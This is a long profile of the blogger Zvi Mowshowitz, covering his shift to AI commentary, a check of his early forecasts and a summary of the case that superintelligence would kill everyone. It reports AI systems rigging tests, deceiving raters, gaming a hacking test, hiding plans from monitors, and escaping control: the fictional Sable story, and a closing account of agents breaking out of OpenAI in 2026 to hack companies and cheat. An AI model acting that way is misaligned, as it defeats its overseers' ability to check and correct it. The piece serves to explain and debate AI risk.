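# Zvi Mowshowitz's turn from COVID and games writing to AI risk commentary

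## How a games and COVID writer came to cover AI

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer who publishes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. He first became known as a professional player of the strategy card game Magic: The Gathering, and entered its Hall of Fame in 2007. From 2020 to early 2023 he wrote a widely read weekly report on the COVID-19 pandemic. Since February 2023 he has written mainly about artificial intelligence, including the possibility that it will kill everyone, which he takes very seriously.

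Five terms recur in Mowshowitz's writing about AI. A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns to predict text. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do the full range of human mental work. A superintelligence is an AI that is smarter and more capable than humans in every area. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its makers, or humanity, actually want. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future.

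### Before the pandemic

Mowshowitz earned a degree in mathematics at Columbia University and played Magic at the top level from the late 1990s. He was on the American team that won the 1999 world championship, won the 2001 Pro Tour event in Tokyo, and earned more than $140,000 in prize money. Outside the game, he worked for the gambling industry in Las Vegas, traded at Jane Street Capital, and ran MetaMed, a company that analysed medical research and closed in 2015. In 2020 he was developing a digital card game called Emergents. Much of this was paid work that involved judging odds, a habit he carried into his blog.

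He also belongs to the rationalist community, which centers on the forum LessWrong, studies how to reason well, and has long discussed AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the community's founding essays, the Sequences, connected those two interests. He hoped that people who learned to think well in general would then be able to think well about AI. Mowshowitz sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that grew out of the same community.

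Mowshowitz's essays from before the pandemic are mostly about how people and institutions go wrong. "Slack", from 2017, is about spare time, money or attention, which he defines as "the absence of binding constraints on behavior". He argues that people cannot do anything worthwhile without it. A book-length series on "moral mazes", begun in December 2019, builds on a study of corporate managers by the sociologist Robert Jackall. Mowshowitz argues there that people inside large organisations come to spend all their effort on manipulating the system, and to regard that as virtuous. He still recommends both works, neither of which depends on current events.

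### The weekly COVID posts

Mowshowitz says his COVID writing was unplanned. He had warned friends and colleagues early, but published nothing about the virus until 2 March 2020 because he did not think it was his place to speak. He then wrote posts on how the virus spreads, whether the size of the first dose of virus matters, and a popular forecasting model that he called obvious nonsense. An online debate with the economist Robin Hanson spurred him to do more. On 17 April 2020 he published the first of his weekly updates, not realising that he was starting a series.

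Mowshowitz's updates ran for almost three years and compared his predictions with the results. *Covid 2/16/23* (2023), for example, predicted 210,000 reported cases and 2,625 deaths for the week ahead, and the next issue reported 210,000 cases and 2,396 deaths. The updates also had sections on research, policy and whatever else had caught his eye. By the autumn of 2022 they contained so much other material that he had to divide them. In *Covid 10/13/22* (2022) he announced that the COVID posts would from then on cover only COVID, and that a second post would cover the rest.

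Before AI displaced his weekly COVID post, Mowshowitz was already unsure when it would stop making sense to continue it. In *Covid 2/2/23* (2023), written as the US government set an end date for its official COVID emergency, he explained that he had planned to stop when there was nothing left to report, but there was something every week.

### Sydney

Mowshowitz had meanwhile been writing about AI occasionally on his blog. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, he wrote "Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day", about ways around the chatbot's safeguards. At the top of his first weekly AI post, he later listed that piece with four others: "Next Level Seinfeld", "Escape Velocity From Bullshit Jobs", a review of the horror film *M3GAN*, and "On AGI Ruin", a long response to Yudkowsky from June 2022. Only the last discusses existential risk at length.

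In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, internally named Sydney, to its search engine Bing. When one user asked for cinema times, it repeatedly gave the year as 2022. It produced threats against a man who had published its hidden instructions. In a long exchange with a *New York Times* reporter, it generated declarations of love and claims that the reporter was unhappily married. Microsoft responded by limiting each chat to five messages and each user to fifty a day.

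On 16 February Mowshowitz told his COVID readers that his open browser tabs were all about Bing. He had "half-joked" that he would have to switch to weekly AI posts, and everyone who replied had taken the idea seriously and liked it. One commenter on that issue asked where the AI news was.

*AI #1: Sydney and Bing* followed within days. It covers events up to 19 February in twenty sections, on subjects ranging from amusing transcripts to the stock market to the end of the world. Mowshowitz began with his limitations. He called himself an amateur, "the same way I am one everywhere else". He said he would leave out most technical matter, partly because he was not up to speed on it, and that readers who wanted depth should go elsewhere. He also had to write quickly, which left little time for experts to check a draft. To explain why Sydney behaved so differently from ChatGPT, he quoted at length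 the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who guessed that Microsoft had rushed out an early GPT-4 without the training from human feedback that had made ChatGPT so polite. Mowshowitz thought this the most likely explanation.

Mowshowitz thought he knew some fairly easy ways to make chatbots state fewer falsehoods, but he chose not to publish them. He reasoned that publishing would be pointless if the ideas were wrong and would speed up AI progress, which he considered dangerous, if they were right. Few technology reporters withhold ideas for that reason, and his decision shows how developed his view of AI already was when he began his weekly posts.

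Mowshowitz ended his COVID series on 23 February 2023 with *Covid 2/23/23*. He wrote that he would stop seeking out COVID information and making formal predictions, and that he had to turn instead to the possibility of AI "destroying all value in the universe", a subject he would not have picked. Most commenters thanked or congratulated him. One said they had already given up on the COVID posts because the information no longer mattered enough, and looked forward to whatever came next.

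On 1 March he published *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, for readers who were frightened about AI. He advised them to keep living normal lives. He argued that saving for retirement, building a career and having children make sense across a wide range of futures, while someone who runs up debts expecting the world to end will be ruined if it does not. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-4, and the fourth weekly issue was about it. By then AI was the blog's regular subject.

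### Did he change his mind or his subject?

Mowshowitz went from writing about pandemic statistics to writing about human extinction within a week, but the evidence suggests that at least his belief in the danger of AI was not sudden.

Mowshowitz did not treat the threats made by Sydney, the Bing chatbot, as a discovery about what AI systems want. He wrote that a text predictor's answer to a question about its feelings deserves little weight. He also quoted the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who argued that most of the alarming transcripts were probably not cases of misalignment, since a model can output a threat without containing any plan to carry it out. Mowshowitz saw no short-term danger of catastrophe from Bing, but he was struck by the reaction to it. People who had never worried about AI were now worried, which he thought might serve as a useful fire alarm. The technology companies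 had also begun to race each other, which he regarded as a disaster that people in his circle had predicted for years.

Mowshowitz remarked that he had met every bad argument in *AI #1* many times before. He also wrote that he had "always expected" any takeoff to be a "hard takeoff", in which an AGI improves itself so fast that humans lose control within days or less. The same post lists 21 basic points about the danger, which he offered as a primer for newcomers.

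Mowshowitz wrote *On AGI Ruin* about half a year before ChatGPT was released, so it is better evidence of his earlier views than later recollection, which is often unreliable. It condenses Yudkowsky's case for doom into ten claims. Mowshowitz accepted five "for all practical purposes", including that a powerful unsafe AGI quickly kills everyone and allows no second attempt, and that most work meant to make AI safe ends up making it more capable. He mostly accepted three more, with less confidence. He doubted the claim that AGI was coming more or less on schedule and that five other groups would be able to follow within two years of the first group's success. He agreed that the tenth claim, doom itself, followed from the other nine, and he considered its probability unacceptably high even if all his doubts were justified.

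His doubt about the schedule is consistent with the "always expected" remark. In June 2022 he doubted how soon AGI would arrive and how quickly rivals would catch up, while the remark was about a hard takeoff, which would happen after an AGI exists. His stated view on arrival dates had barely changed eight months later, in February 2023, even after the release of ChatGPT and Sydney. He still thought AGI was less likely to come soon than did most of the people he knew who took alignment seriously.

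The evidence that Mowshowitz took AI risk seriously before 2022 comes mainly from his own recollection. In *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 1 February 2024, he traced his view to the "foom" debates of 2008, in which Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over whether an AI could rapidly bootstrap itself to overwhelming power. Mowshowitz thought Yudkowsky was "centrally right", though not in every detail or in his level of confidence. He also said that almost all his charitable giving over the years had gone to CFAR and to Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The host, Rob Wiblin, mentioned that Mowshowitz had once worked at MIRI. Donations and a job are better evidence than a recollected opinion, although the account of the donations is also his own. He probably did hold the view for a long time, but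 it is harder to establish how strongly he held it in, say, 2015.

Although he already held these views about AI, Mowshowitz spent three years writing about COVID. He said in the interview that he had not thought he could help with AI. MIRI's approach called for exceptional mathematics, and he did not build AI systems or study machine learning, so he gave money and left the work to others. His view of his own usefulness changed in the year after *AI #1*, when he found that he could help by following the news and explaining it, which he called "very invigorating to learn".

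He had hesitated in the same way at each earlier step. He held back on COVID until March 2020 because he did not think it was his place to speak. He had not meant to write *On AGI Ruin* either. In its opening note, he explains that he lacked technical knowledge and feared making stupid errors, but that anonymous sponsors persuaded him the piece was worth writing by paying for his time. In February 2023, the encouragement came from readers responding to a half-joke.

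A less charitable explanation, that Mowshowitz followed readers from a fading pandemic to AI, is partly right. He had a weekly slot to fill and was already looking for a way out of the COVID series, and without Sydney the weekly AI post might have started months later or not at all. But the news explains the timing better than the content. He had written a commentary on Yudkowsky eight months earlier, and he told his readers that he would rather be writing about something else. A writer chasing a trend would not usually do either.

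### What the blog became

The weekly post kept much of its old format. "In Other Covid News", a regular heading in the pandemic updates, became "In Other AI News". That heading and "They Took Our Jobs", on automation, both date from the first issue, *AI #1*, and still appear in the issue of 3 December 2026. The first issue also used "mundane utility", his phrase for the everyday usefulness of LLMs. *AI #1* had no equivalent of the old table of predictions and results, so anyone who wants to check his AI forecasts has to find them in the prose.

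Each issue starts with what language models can and cannot usefully do, moves on to everyday harms and benefits and the week's products and deals, and later covers catastrophic and existential risk and the public argument about it. In the table of contents, Mowshowitz bolds the parts he thinks are most important, and he tells people to skip the rest. He writes on the blog's "about" page that he hopes readers who come for the useful part will stay for the part about risk.

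Mowshowitz has published his AI update almost every week since it began. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), in which he apologised for being behind after a holiday, came out roughly 196 weeks after the first issue. The update is one of about five posts he publishes in a typical week. In the week of #197, the others included pieces on a new OpenAI model and on a proposal for AI legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2024 he told 80,000 Hours that he spent an average of six or seven hours a day on AI. The notes to an August 2026 podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, describe his blog as the closest thing the field has to "a running chronicle". By then he was using an AI model to check finished drafts for errors and weak spots. He still wrote everything himself and said he would do so even if a model could take over, because writing is how he thinks.

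He now considers himself a journalist, though his rules are friendlier to sources than the profession's usual ones. A source may put a remark off the record after making it, as long as Mowshowitz has not yet published it. He aims for speed and acknowledges that he cannot fully check everything, that he often corrects posts after emailing them out, and that he does not know whether he makes too many errors or too few. His weekly post is therefore a good way to find out what happened and where to look, but less reliable on any single detail. In *Balsa Update and General Thank You*, from December 2023, he expressed the modest hope that he had helped readers keep pace with events, make better decisions and check Twitter less.

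Everything on the blog is free, and paid subscribers get nothing extra. Mowshowitz asks people not to pay unless they want to give him money and can afford to. He also consults, charging most clients $1,000 an hour, and accepts commissions for posts.

Mowshowitz still writes about his older subjects, but less. Housing, fertility, education and medicine get periodic roundups, and a monthly post collects other material that is not about AI. That monthly series reached its 48th instalment in November 2026, so at one a month it would have begun around December 2022, just after he separated the COVID news from everything else. Balsa Research, a small think tank he founded, campaigns on American policy questions such as the Jones Act, a 1920 law that restricts shipping between US ports. He has cut back most on games. He noticed that posts about them lost him subscribers, so he now covers them almost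 only in short comments in the monthly roundup.

Mowshowitz also lost some earlier readers. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by someone with a background in academic social science, mentions that the reviewer read Mowshowitz until the blog switched to AI. That is only one person, and it doesn't show how many readers left or how many new ones arrived. AI news dates so fast that much of what Mowshowitz writes about it is soon obsolete, and he has said he is sad to have drifted away from the kind of lasting essays that made his name.

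## How his early forecasts about AI have held up

Mowshowitz rarely gave probabilities for his early AI forecasts, but some are specific enough to check. The eight below, chosen without regard to whether they came true, are from four posts he wrote between February and April 2023: *AI #1*, *AI #2*, *AI #3* and *On AutoGPT*. The first four are his clearest early statements about AGI timing, LLM reliability, China and programming. The other four give a date or the size of a change.

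| Forecast | Date | How firmly he put it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will probably come later than his better-informed friends think, but very soon by the public's standards | February 2023 | Plainly, but without dates | Too vague on the friends, right on the public |
| Someone will cut hallucinations from 20% to 2% | March 2023 | "I fully expect someone to do it" | Too vague to score |
| China is choosing censorship over AI and will deploy little of use | March 2023 | Flatly on the choice, conditionally on the result | Wrong |
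| AI would already speed up his coding by more than 20%, and the gain will grow | February 2023 | "Very little doubt" | Right about the growth |
| LLM prices will fall much further, by orders of magnitude | March 2023 | Likely | Right |
| Deepfake videos will be far less obvious by the 2024 election | March 2023 | Plainly | Right |
| AI agents that nobody can shut down will be loose online by the end of 2023 | April 2023 | Flatly, after a general warning | Wrong |
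| Virtual worlds full of LLM characters will be popular within a year, and VR will boom | April 2023 | Flatly, after the same warning | Wrong |

### When AGI would arrive

Mowshowitz gave no dates in *AI #1*, but he was slightly more specific in his advice to worried readers on 1 March 2023. He described his timelines as "substantially longer and less confident" than those of Yudkowsky, who would have been very surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2050. Mowshowitz did not think AI would inevitably transform the world within his readers' lifetimes. He called it plausible that developers would run out of training data and their systems would level off not far above those of 2023, and also plausible that regulation would keep AI out of much of the economy.

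The levelling-off did not happen. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. That figure was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. This result is hard to reconcile with a plateau, although most of METR's tasks involve software, so it does not show that AI can do the full range of human mental work.

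Mowshowitz's expectations have changed considerably. On 19 November 2026, he wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continue and nobody slows down, superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year, and perhaps even AIs able to do all remote work or overthrow governments. His next sentence was "We also might not." Since he said only what might happen, no outcome in the coming year could prove him wrong. Still, he would not have written this in 2023. The change suggests that his early timelines were too long and that the friends he disagreed with were closer to the truth, but he recorded neither their dates nor his own, so I would not count this as a failed forecast. He was clearly right that AI would advance sooner than people who paid no attention to it expected, but that was an easy prediction to get right.

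### Hallucinations

Robin Hanson doubted that ChatGPT would soon have much impact, because it so often hallucinated (presented something false as fact). In *AI #2* Mowshowitz replied that he expected "dramatic and rapid improvement" over the next few years, although not the reliability a self-driving car needs. Cutting the hallucination rate from 20% to 2% seemed "super doable" to him, and he thought he could do it himself with one excellent engineer.

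He had kept his ideas about this to himself in *AI #1*. In *AI #2* he asked whether developers had tried an obvious one, which was to have human raters check the answers, punish false ones harshly, and give generous partial credit for "I don't know".

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" that measures how often a model guesses on the questions it fails to answer correctly, which differs from what his number measures. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm gave GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59%. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

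A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other ten gives about six false answers. A model that answers only 50 correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest also gives about six, even though its "hallucination rate" is far better. Mowshowitz did not define his 20%, but he presumably meant a share of all answers in ordinary use, which these tests do not measure.

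The results do support his suggestion about training. Argon's 4% shows that a developer can get a model to hold back nearly every time it doesn't know the answer, although a very capable model will not necessarily do so, as with Astra's 59%. My guess is that he was right about what was possible, but his forecast didn't state a denominator, so I can't call it right without qualification.

### China

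His worst miss of the eight was about Chinese AI. In early 2023 Chinese companies were rushing to build chatbots, and one of the first, ChatYuan, went offline within days for breaking Chinese rules. Mowshowitz wrote approvingly that China was "choosing censorship and social stability over AI development".

He reasoned that training can make an LLM follow arbitrary restrictions most of the time, but cannot stop determined people from getting it to break them. If the censors tolerated no mistakes, no company could safely release a capable model. "If this model is true", he wrote, China would be unable to deploy anything very useful. He also relayed a second problem, the shortage of good Chinese text to train on. He repeated the point about censorship a week later in *AI #3*.

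By late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, and they trail the leading American systems by months. Limited access to chips now seems to constrain Chinese developers more than censorship does. *The Business Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expected to wait a year or more between major releases if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026).

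Mowshowitz's conditional forecast may still be true. He had also written that the standard would be impossible to meet unless the authorities compromised a little, and evidently they tolerated enough mistakes for companies to release their models. But in his weekly summary he stated the condition, that China was choosing censorship over AI development, as fact, and it was false. The claim also mattered to his wider argument, because he hoped China's choice would deprive American companies of the excuse that China would otherwise get there first.

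### Programming, prices and deepfakes

Mowshowitz had "very little doubt" that if he sat down to write a lot of code, he would be over 20% faster than before GitHub Copilot, an early AI programming assistant. He never measured this, so the figure is only a guess about himself. He also predicted that the advantage would grow, and that has held up well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

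MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. So more code does not always mean more useful software, but this doesn't count against Mowshowitz, because his claim was about speed.

OpenAI had just cut the price of using ChatGPT through its programming interface by 90%, and Mowshowitz inferred that more cuts of that size were likely. Later that month, GPT-4 came out at $30 per million tokens (short chunks of text) of input and $60 per million of output. In November 2026, he listed Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a far stronger model, at $3 for input and $15 for output.

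Mowshowitz made his deepfake forecast after seeing a fake video of Senator Elizabeth Warren. The voice was excellent, but he found the video "utterly and obviously fake" because people do not move like that when they talk. He expected the difference to be much harder to notice by the 2024 election. In February 2024, police in Hong Kong reported that a finance worker had been tricked into paying out about $25 million by deepfakes of colleagues on a video call. This is only one case, but it is the kind of deception he thought the Warren video could not yet achieve.

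### Agents

*On AutoGPT* contains Mowshowitz's longest list of early predictions. AutoGPT was a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set itself tasks, carry them out and add new ones. It was then the most popular project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but Mowshowitz summarized its achievements so far as "absolutely nothing". He still thought agents were the future, and that it was good for people to build weak ones early, because otherwise the first agents would run on models that were already dangerous.

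Mowshowitz got the general direction right. He predicted that AI agents would stay limited and overhyped in the short term, that the useful ones would do bounded tasks with a human checking their work, and that economic pressure would then push people to give them more authority. His timing was worse. He guessed that agents would start to matter economically in about a year, but nearly two years later, in March 2025, METR found that the best models still succeeded only about half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour.

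Both of the dated forecasts in the table failed. No agent that humans were unable to shut down came to public notice in 2023. ChaosGPT, which someone had instructed to destroy humanity, was running by then, but its owner could turn it off. The forecast about virtual worlds followed an experiment in which researchers at Stanford and Google filled a small simulated town with 25 LLM characters that made plans and talked to each other. Mowshowitz expected popular commercial versions within a year and "lots of them in 2024", and thought they would become the best-known use of virtual reality. There were demonstrations but no boom, and VR remained niche.

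He had warned readers that making predictions is how one "looks like an idiot", and that he would probably change his mind about many of these by the end of May. That is a reason to judge him gently, but the forecasts he got wrong still count as wrong.

The three forecasts he got right are mostly about technology getting better or cheaper, while the three he got wrong depend more on what people would do with it: what Chinese officials would permit, what reckless users would release, and what players would enjoy. Eight forecasts are too few to establish a pattern, but this difference is reasonable to keep in mind when reading him.

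### His own verdict

In 2026 Mowshowitz reviewed eleven AI posts from 2022 and 2023 that he had once chosen as his best, and marked those he thinks still hold up. He considers five out of date. He thinks the international AI summits and President Biden's executive order on AI "essentially failed". He also thinks responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more capable, have turned into something very different. To him, AutoGPT now seems "quaint" and Google's Gemini 1.0 is "a distant memory".

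That leaves six posts, including his response to Yudkowsky's case for doom, his account of the fight over control of OpenAI in November 2023, and his advice to the worried. Most of the six are arguments or general advice, while the posts that became dated were about a particular policy or product. He was judging whether the posts are still worth reading, not whether their forecasts came true. For example, the advice post's case for living a normal life does not depend on a date, but its long timelines no longer match what he writes.

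### Forecasts with numbers

He gave no probabilities for any of the eight AI forecasts, so nobody can calculate a score for them. His COVID writing is better suited to scoring. His first post about the Omicron variant, published on 26 November 2021 as it was starting to spread, ended with a list of probabilities.

| What might happen | His probability | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Omicron displaces the Delta variant | 70% | Yes |
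| It substantially weakens existing immunity | 50% | Yes |
| It has at least a 100% transmission advantage in practice | 30% | Probably |
| It is substantially more virulent than Delta | 25% | No |
| US hospitals are widely overwhelmed, with large new lockdowns | 20% | No |
| Omicron boosters arrive within six months of the last shot | 15% | No |
| Vaccinated people lose protection against severe disease | 5% | No |
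| Drugs such as Paxlovid work less well | 5% | No |

A Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Mowshowitz scores about 0.12 here, or 0.07 if the doubtful third row counts as a no. That is good for forecasts he wrote in a hurry within a day or so of the first alarm, though the questions overlap and several were easy. His largest error was discounting the early reports of how fast Omicron was spreading. He may have been compensating for his forecast about the Alpha variant, when he put 70% on a large wave in the spring of 2021 that never came. He later said about 45% would have been better.

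Mowshowitz also graded the odds he gave in April 2021 on a list of yearly predictions by the blogger Scott Alexander, covering politics, markets, COVID and Alexander's personal life. He did not calculate a score, because he cares more about whether the reasoning was sound, but he was "rather unhappy" with the result and called the COVID part a disaster. He had put 60% on a new variant becoming widespread and 70% on US cases falling below 10,000 a day by December, without noticing that the two forecasts were hard to reconcile. A reader calculated Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.16 for Mowshowitz, 0.20 for Alexander and 0.14 for prediction markets. Mowshowitz had the advantage of seeing Alexander's numbers first. He did a little worse than the markets, which is respectable but not exceptional.

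### Why the record says little about extinction

Mowshowitz's most important forecast is that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and his track record can hardly test it. The forecast only applies if someone builds such an AI, so it is compatible with every year in which nobody does. If it came true, nobody would be left to record the result. If a superintelligence arrived and people survived, that would be strong evidence against anyone who had been certain that everyone would die, but weaker evidence against Mowshowitz, who in *AI #2* called that outcome "highly probable (although not near certain)".

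There is also no set of similar cases that would show how often he is right. People get good at predicting next year's prices or next week's COVID deaths through quick feedback and many chances to correct mistakes. Mowshowitz pointed out in the same post that people who warn of a disaster look foolish if others prevent it and get no thanks if it happens. His example was nuclear war. The absence of a nuclear war so far does not show that the people who feared one during the Cuban Missile Crisis were wrong about the odds.

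## Why he thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone

Mowshowitz's fullest recent statement of the danger is his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published in September 2025. The review, posted on 19 September, is a long condensation of the book with his own comments. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like today's understanding of AI, then literally every person on Earth will die. Mowshowitz would put "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees.

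Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim. It would not cover present chatbots or a superintelligence built by some method that nobody has invented yet, and they give no date. MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (2025), is worded a little less absolutely than the book's title. In it, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Soares, write that under such conditions "the expected outcome is human extinction".

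Mowshowitz is much less gloomy about AI that falls short of superintelligence. He expects it to cause many problems and offer even more opportunity, and thinks "we can probably muddle through all that". Deepfakes or job losses might do serious harm, but people can repair the damage afterwards.

### Intelligence and goals

Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events towards a chosen outcome. Humans can do both across an unusually wide range of subjects. A superintelligence would do both much better than any human on almost every problem where there is room for improvement.

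When Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they felt that OpenAI's model o1 knew more than any one person but was still "shallow" next to a twelve-year-old, and they did not expect that to last. Mowshowitz calls this a major crux because many people are relying on AIs never to acquire whatever the twelve-year-old has, and he is confident that they will. The comparison already looks outdated in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

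AI might also take a shortcut to superintelligence through runaway self-improvement, which Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008 and the authors call an "intelligence explosion". Physical limits would eventually stop it, but perhaps only far above human level. The authors compare it to a supernova, which doesn't become infinitely hot but does get hot enough to vaporise nearby planets.

Mowshowitz has a reservation about the definition of intelligence, which is that most people do very little steering. He says they run on habit, predicting what comes next much as an LLM does, and only occasionally adjust those habits. He cites the writer Sarah Constantin, who argued in 2019 that humans who are not concentrating are not general intelligences. He thinks autopilot is the right approach for a mind with limited computing power, but that a sufficiently advanced mind without such limits would always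 steer. If so, the passivity of a weak AI is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

The next step is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal. The authors do not use the term, but they illustrate the idea with a car that ends up at a supermarket. However good the driving was, the trip succeeded if the driver wanted groceries and failed if the driver wanted the emergency room. Orthogonality means that nobody can count on an AI becoming benevolent just because it becomes smart. It does not make a bad goal likely, and the authors base that further claim on how developers train AI.

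### Why training would produce the wrong goals

Developers grow an LLM rather than design it. They start with huge arrays of random numbers, called weights, and gradually adjust them so that the model's output better fits a large body of general text, and then a smaller set of particular examples. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows or can read them off the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to predicting a person's traits from their DNA, which is easy for eye colour but not for most other things. Mowshowitz describes research into how models work inside as "making nonzero progress, but not all that much". Human-sounding output also doesn't show that a model thinks like a human. A person can predict what someone will say by imagining being in their place, but a very different kind of mind usually has to do it some other way.

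The authors also argue that as systems become more skilled, they come to behave as if they want things. They use "want" only to describe behaviour, so the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win because it keeps finding winning moves. Training for success favours systems that get around obstacles, just as natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at hunting and finding shelter, and produced creatures with many preferences. Their example is a hacking test in which o1 had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a server that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the server so that it would output the text directly. Mowshowitz thinks that training a model to succeed at one task also makes it more persistent at others. The o1 case is good evidence of resourcefulness on an assigned task, but weaker evidence that a model will acquire aims of its own, which the argument also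 requires.

The authors use evolution to show how a mind could end up with the wrong aims. They expect a training process that selects for some result, X, to produce a set of drives that together lead to X in the conditions of training. For human evolution, X was passing on genes. Ancestors who liked sugar and fat were better nourished, and those who desired sex had more children, so people inherited both drives, but not a desire to pass on as many genes as possible. This hardly mattered while rich food was scarce and reliable contraception did not exist. Now people can eat ice cream that does their health no good and have sex while using birth control, and knowing exactly what evolution selected for does not make them want it.

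AI developers also face the difficulty that what they train for only approximates what they want. In a footnote to *AI #1*, Mowshowitz gave the example of training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. The developer wants a model that is honest and helpful, but the process rewards answers that please the raters, including some that only tell them what they want to hear. Mowshowitz expected that a sufficiently intelligent system trained this way would end up deceiving the raters.

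He saw crude versions of this by 2025. In a Cognitive Revolution interview from 6 September that year, *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he described models that rig a programming test by making their code report success. He also saw growing evidence that the more developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, the less aligned their models become. He doubts that X would be safe even if training instilled it perfectly. In the review he writes that having a sufficiently capable system efficiently maximise almost any specified target will end badly.

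### Why the wrong goals would be fatal

His reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that many of the same steps help achieve very different goals. An AI with almost any ambitious goal does better if it stays switched on, stops people from changing the goal, and gains more intelligence, resources and power.

Humans would then be in the way. Mowshowitz concedes that keeping people around might serve some strange goal well, but thinks it almost certainly would not be the best way to achieve it. The AI could build machines that work better than people do. It would not need to trade for resources it could simply use, and if it wanted pets, it could design better ones than humans. Leaving people alone would also hinder the AI, since they might launch nuclear weapons or build a rival superintelligence, and keeping the Earth cool enough for them would limit how much energy it could generate.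 This argument assumes an AI that pursues its goals to the limit. An AI satisfied with a modest result would have less reason to replace or get rid of people.

Mowshowitz argues that an AI would kill people as a side effect of using the world for something else. He therefore calls its intent "largely irrelevant" and warns readers not to dwell on whether it would try to kill anyone.

He is sure that a superintelligence would win any conflict, and thinks nobody needs to work out how, just as a chess player can know they will lose to a much stronger opponent without knowing which moves will beat them. A superintelligence could pay people to do things, for instance, and the chatbot Truth Terminal already had a crypto wallet nominally worth $51 million. He also recalls that many people called Yudkowsky crazy for saying that a superintelligence could solve special cases of protein folding, the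 problem of predicting a protein's shape. DeepMind then solved much more of the problem without a superintelligence. This is fair evidence that people judge poorly what is possible, but it does not show that every feat in the book is possible.

### One attempt

People usually learn to manage dangerous technology by failing and trying again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this would not work for superintelligence, because a failed attempt would leave nobody alive to try again. They compare it to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot bring back for repairs. Developers can experiment on weaker systems first, but the results are a poor guide to what will happen once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity. They add that any scheme for getting a second attempt would itself have to work the first time.

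Computer security makes the problem harder, because an attacker with enough time will find the one case in billions that breaks a system. The defences therefore have to hold even in situations their designers never imagined.

Mowshowitz expects that if developers use several layers of protection against an AI, the layers will mostly fail together. If each of five layers misses one attack in ten, only one attack in 100,000 gets through when they fail independently, but one in ten gets through when they all miss the same attacks. In the September 2025 interview he said that "all correlations in a crisis go to 1", because an AI clever enough to get past one safeguard would at about the same time become able to hide its plans and model the people checking on it. It would misbehave only when it expected to succeed. Developers catch today's models cheating because the cheating is clumsy, and he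 thinks it would stop being visible just when it became dangerous.

### The story of Sable

The middle of the book tells one story of how extinction might happen. An AI called Sable, running as many copies that are superintelligent as a group, escapes and secretly gathers resources until humans are no longer in charge. It rapidly improves itself only after that, and humanity soon dies out. The authors often have Sable try several tactics at once and say that it doesn't matter which one works. They also make many things harder for Sable than they probably would be, so that the story doesn't depend on luck.

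Mowshowitz picks out three "hard steps" where a reader could object:

- Sable's copies all work together to gather resources for some further goal.
- By learning to act as one, Sable gets well ahead of every other AI.
- Nobody works out what is happening in a way that leads to a coordinated response.

He has answers to the last two objections. Rival superintelligences would change the scenario, but he thinks competition between them would only increase the pressure on humans. He also presumes that plenty of people would suspect something was badly wrong, but that it would make little difference. Countries kept using leaded gasoline for a long time despite clear warning signs. He thinks the best objection, which comes before all three, is that superintelligence might not arise at all.

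Events in 2026 bear on some of this. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Swarms of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI disclosed this only at the end of July, and in August it emerged that things were much worse than the company had implied.

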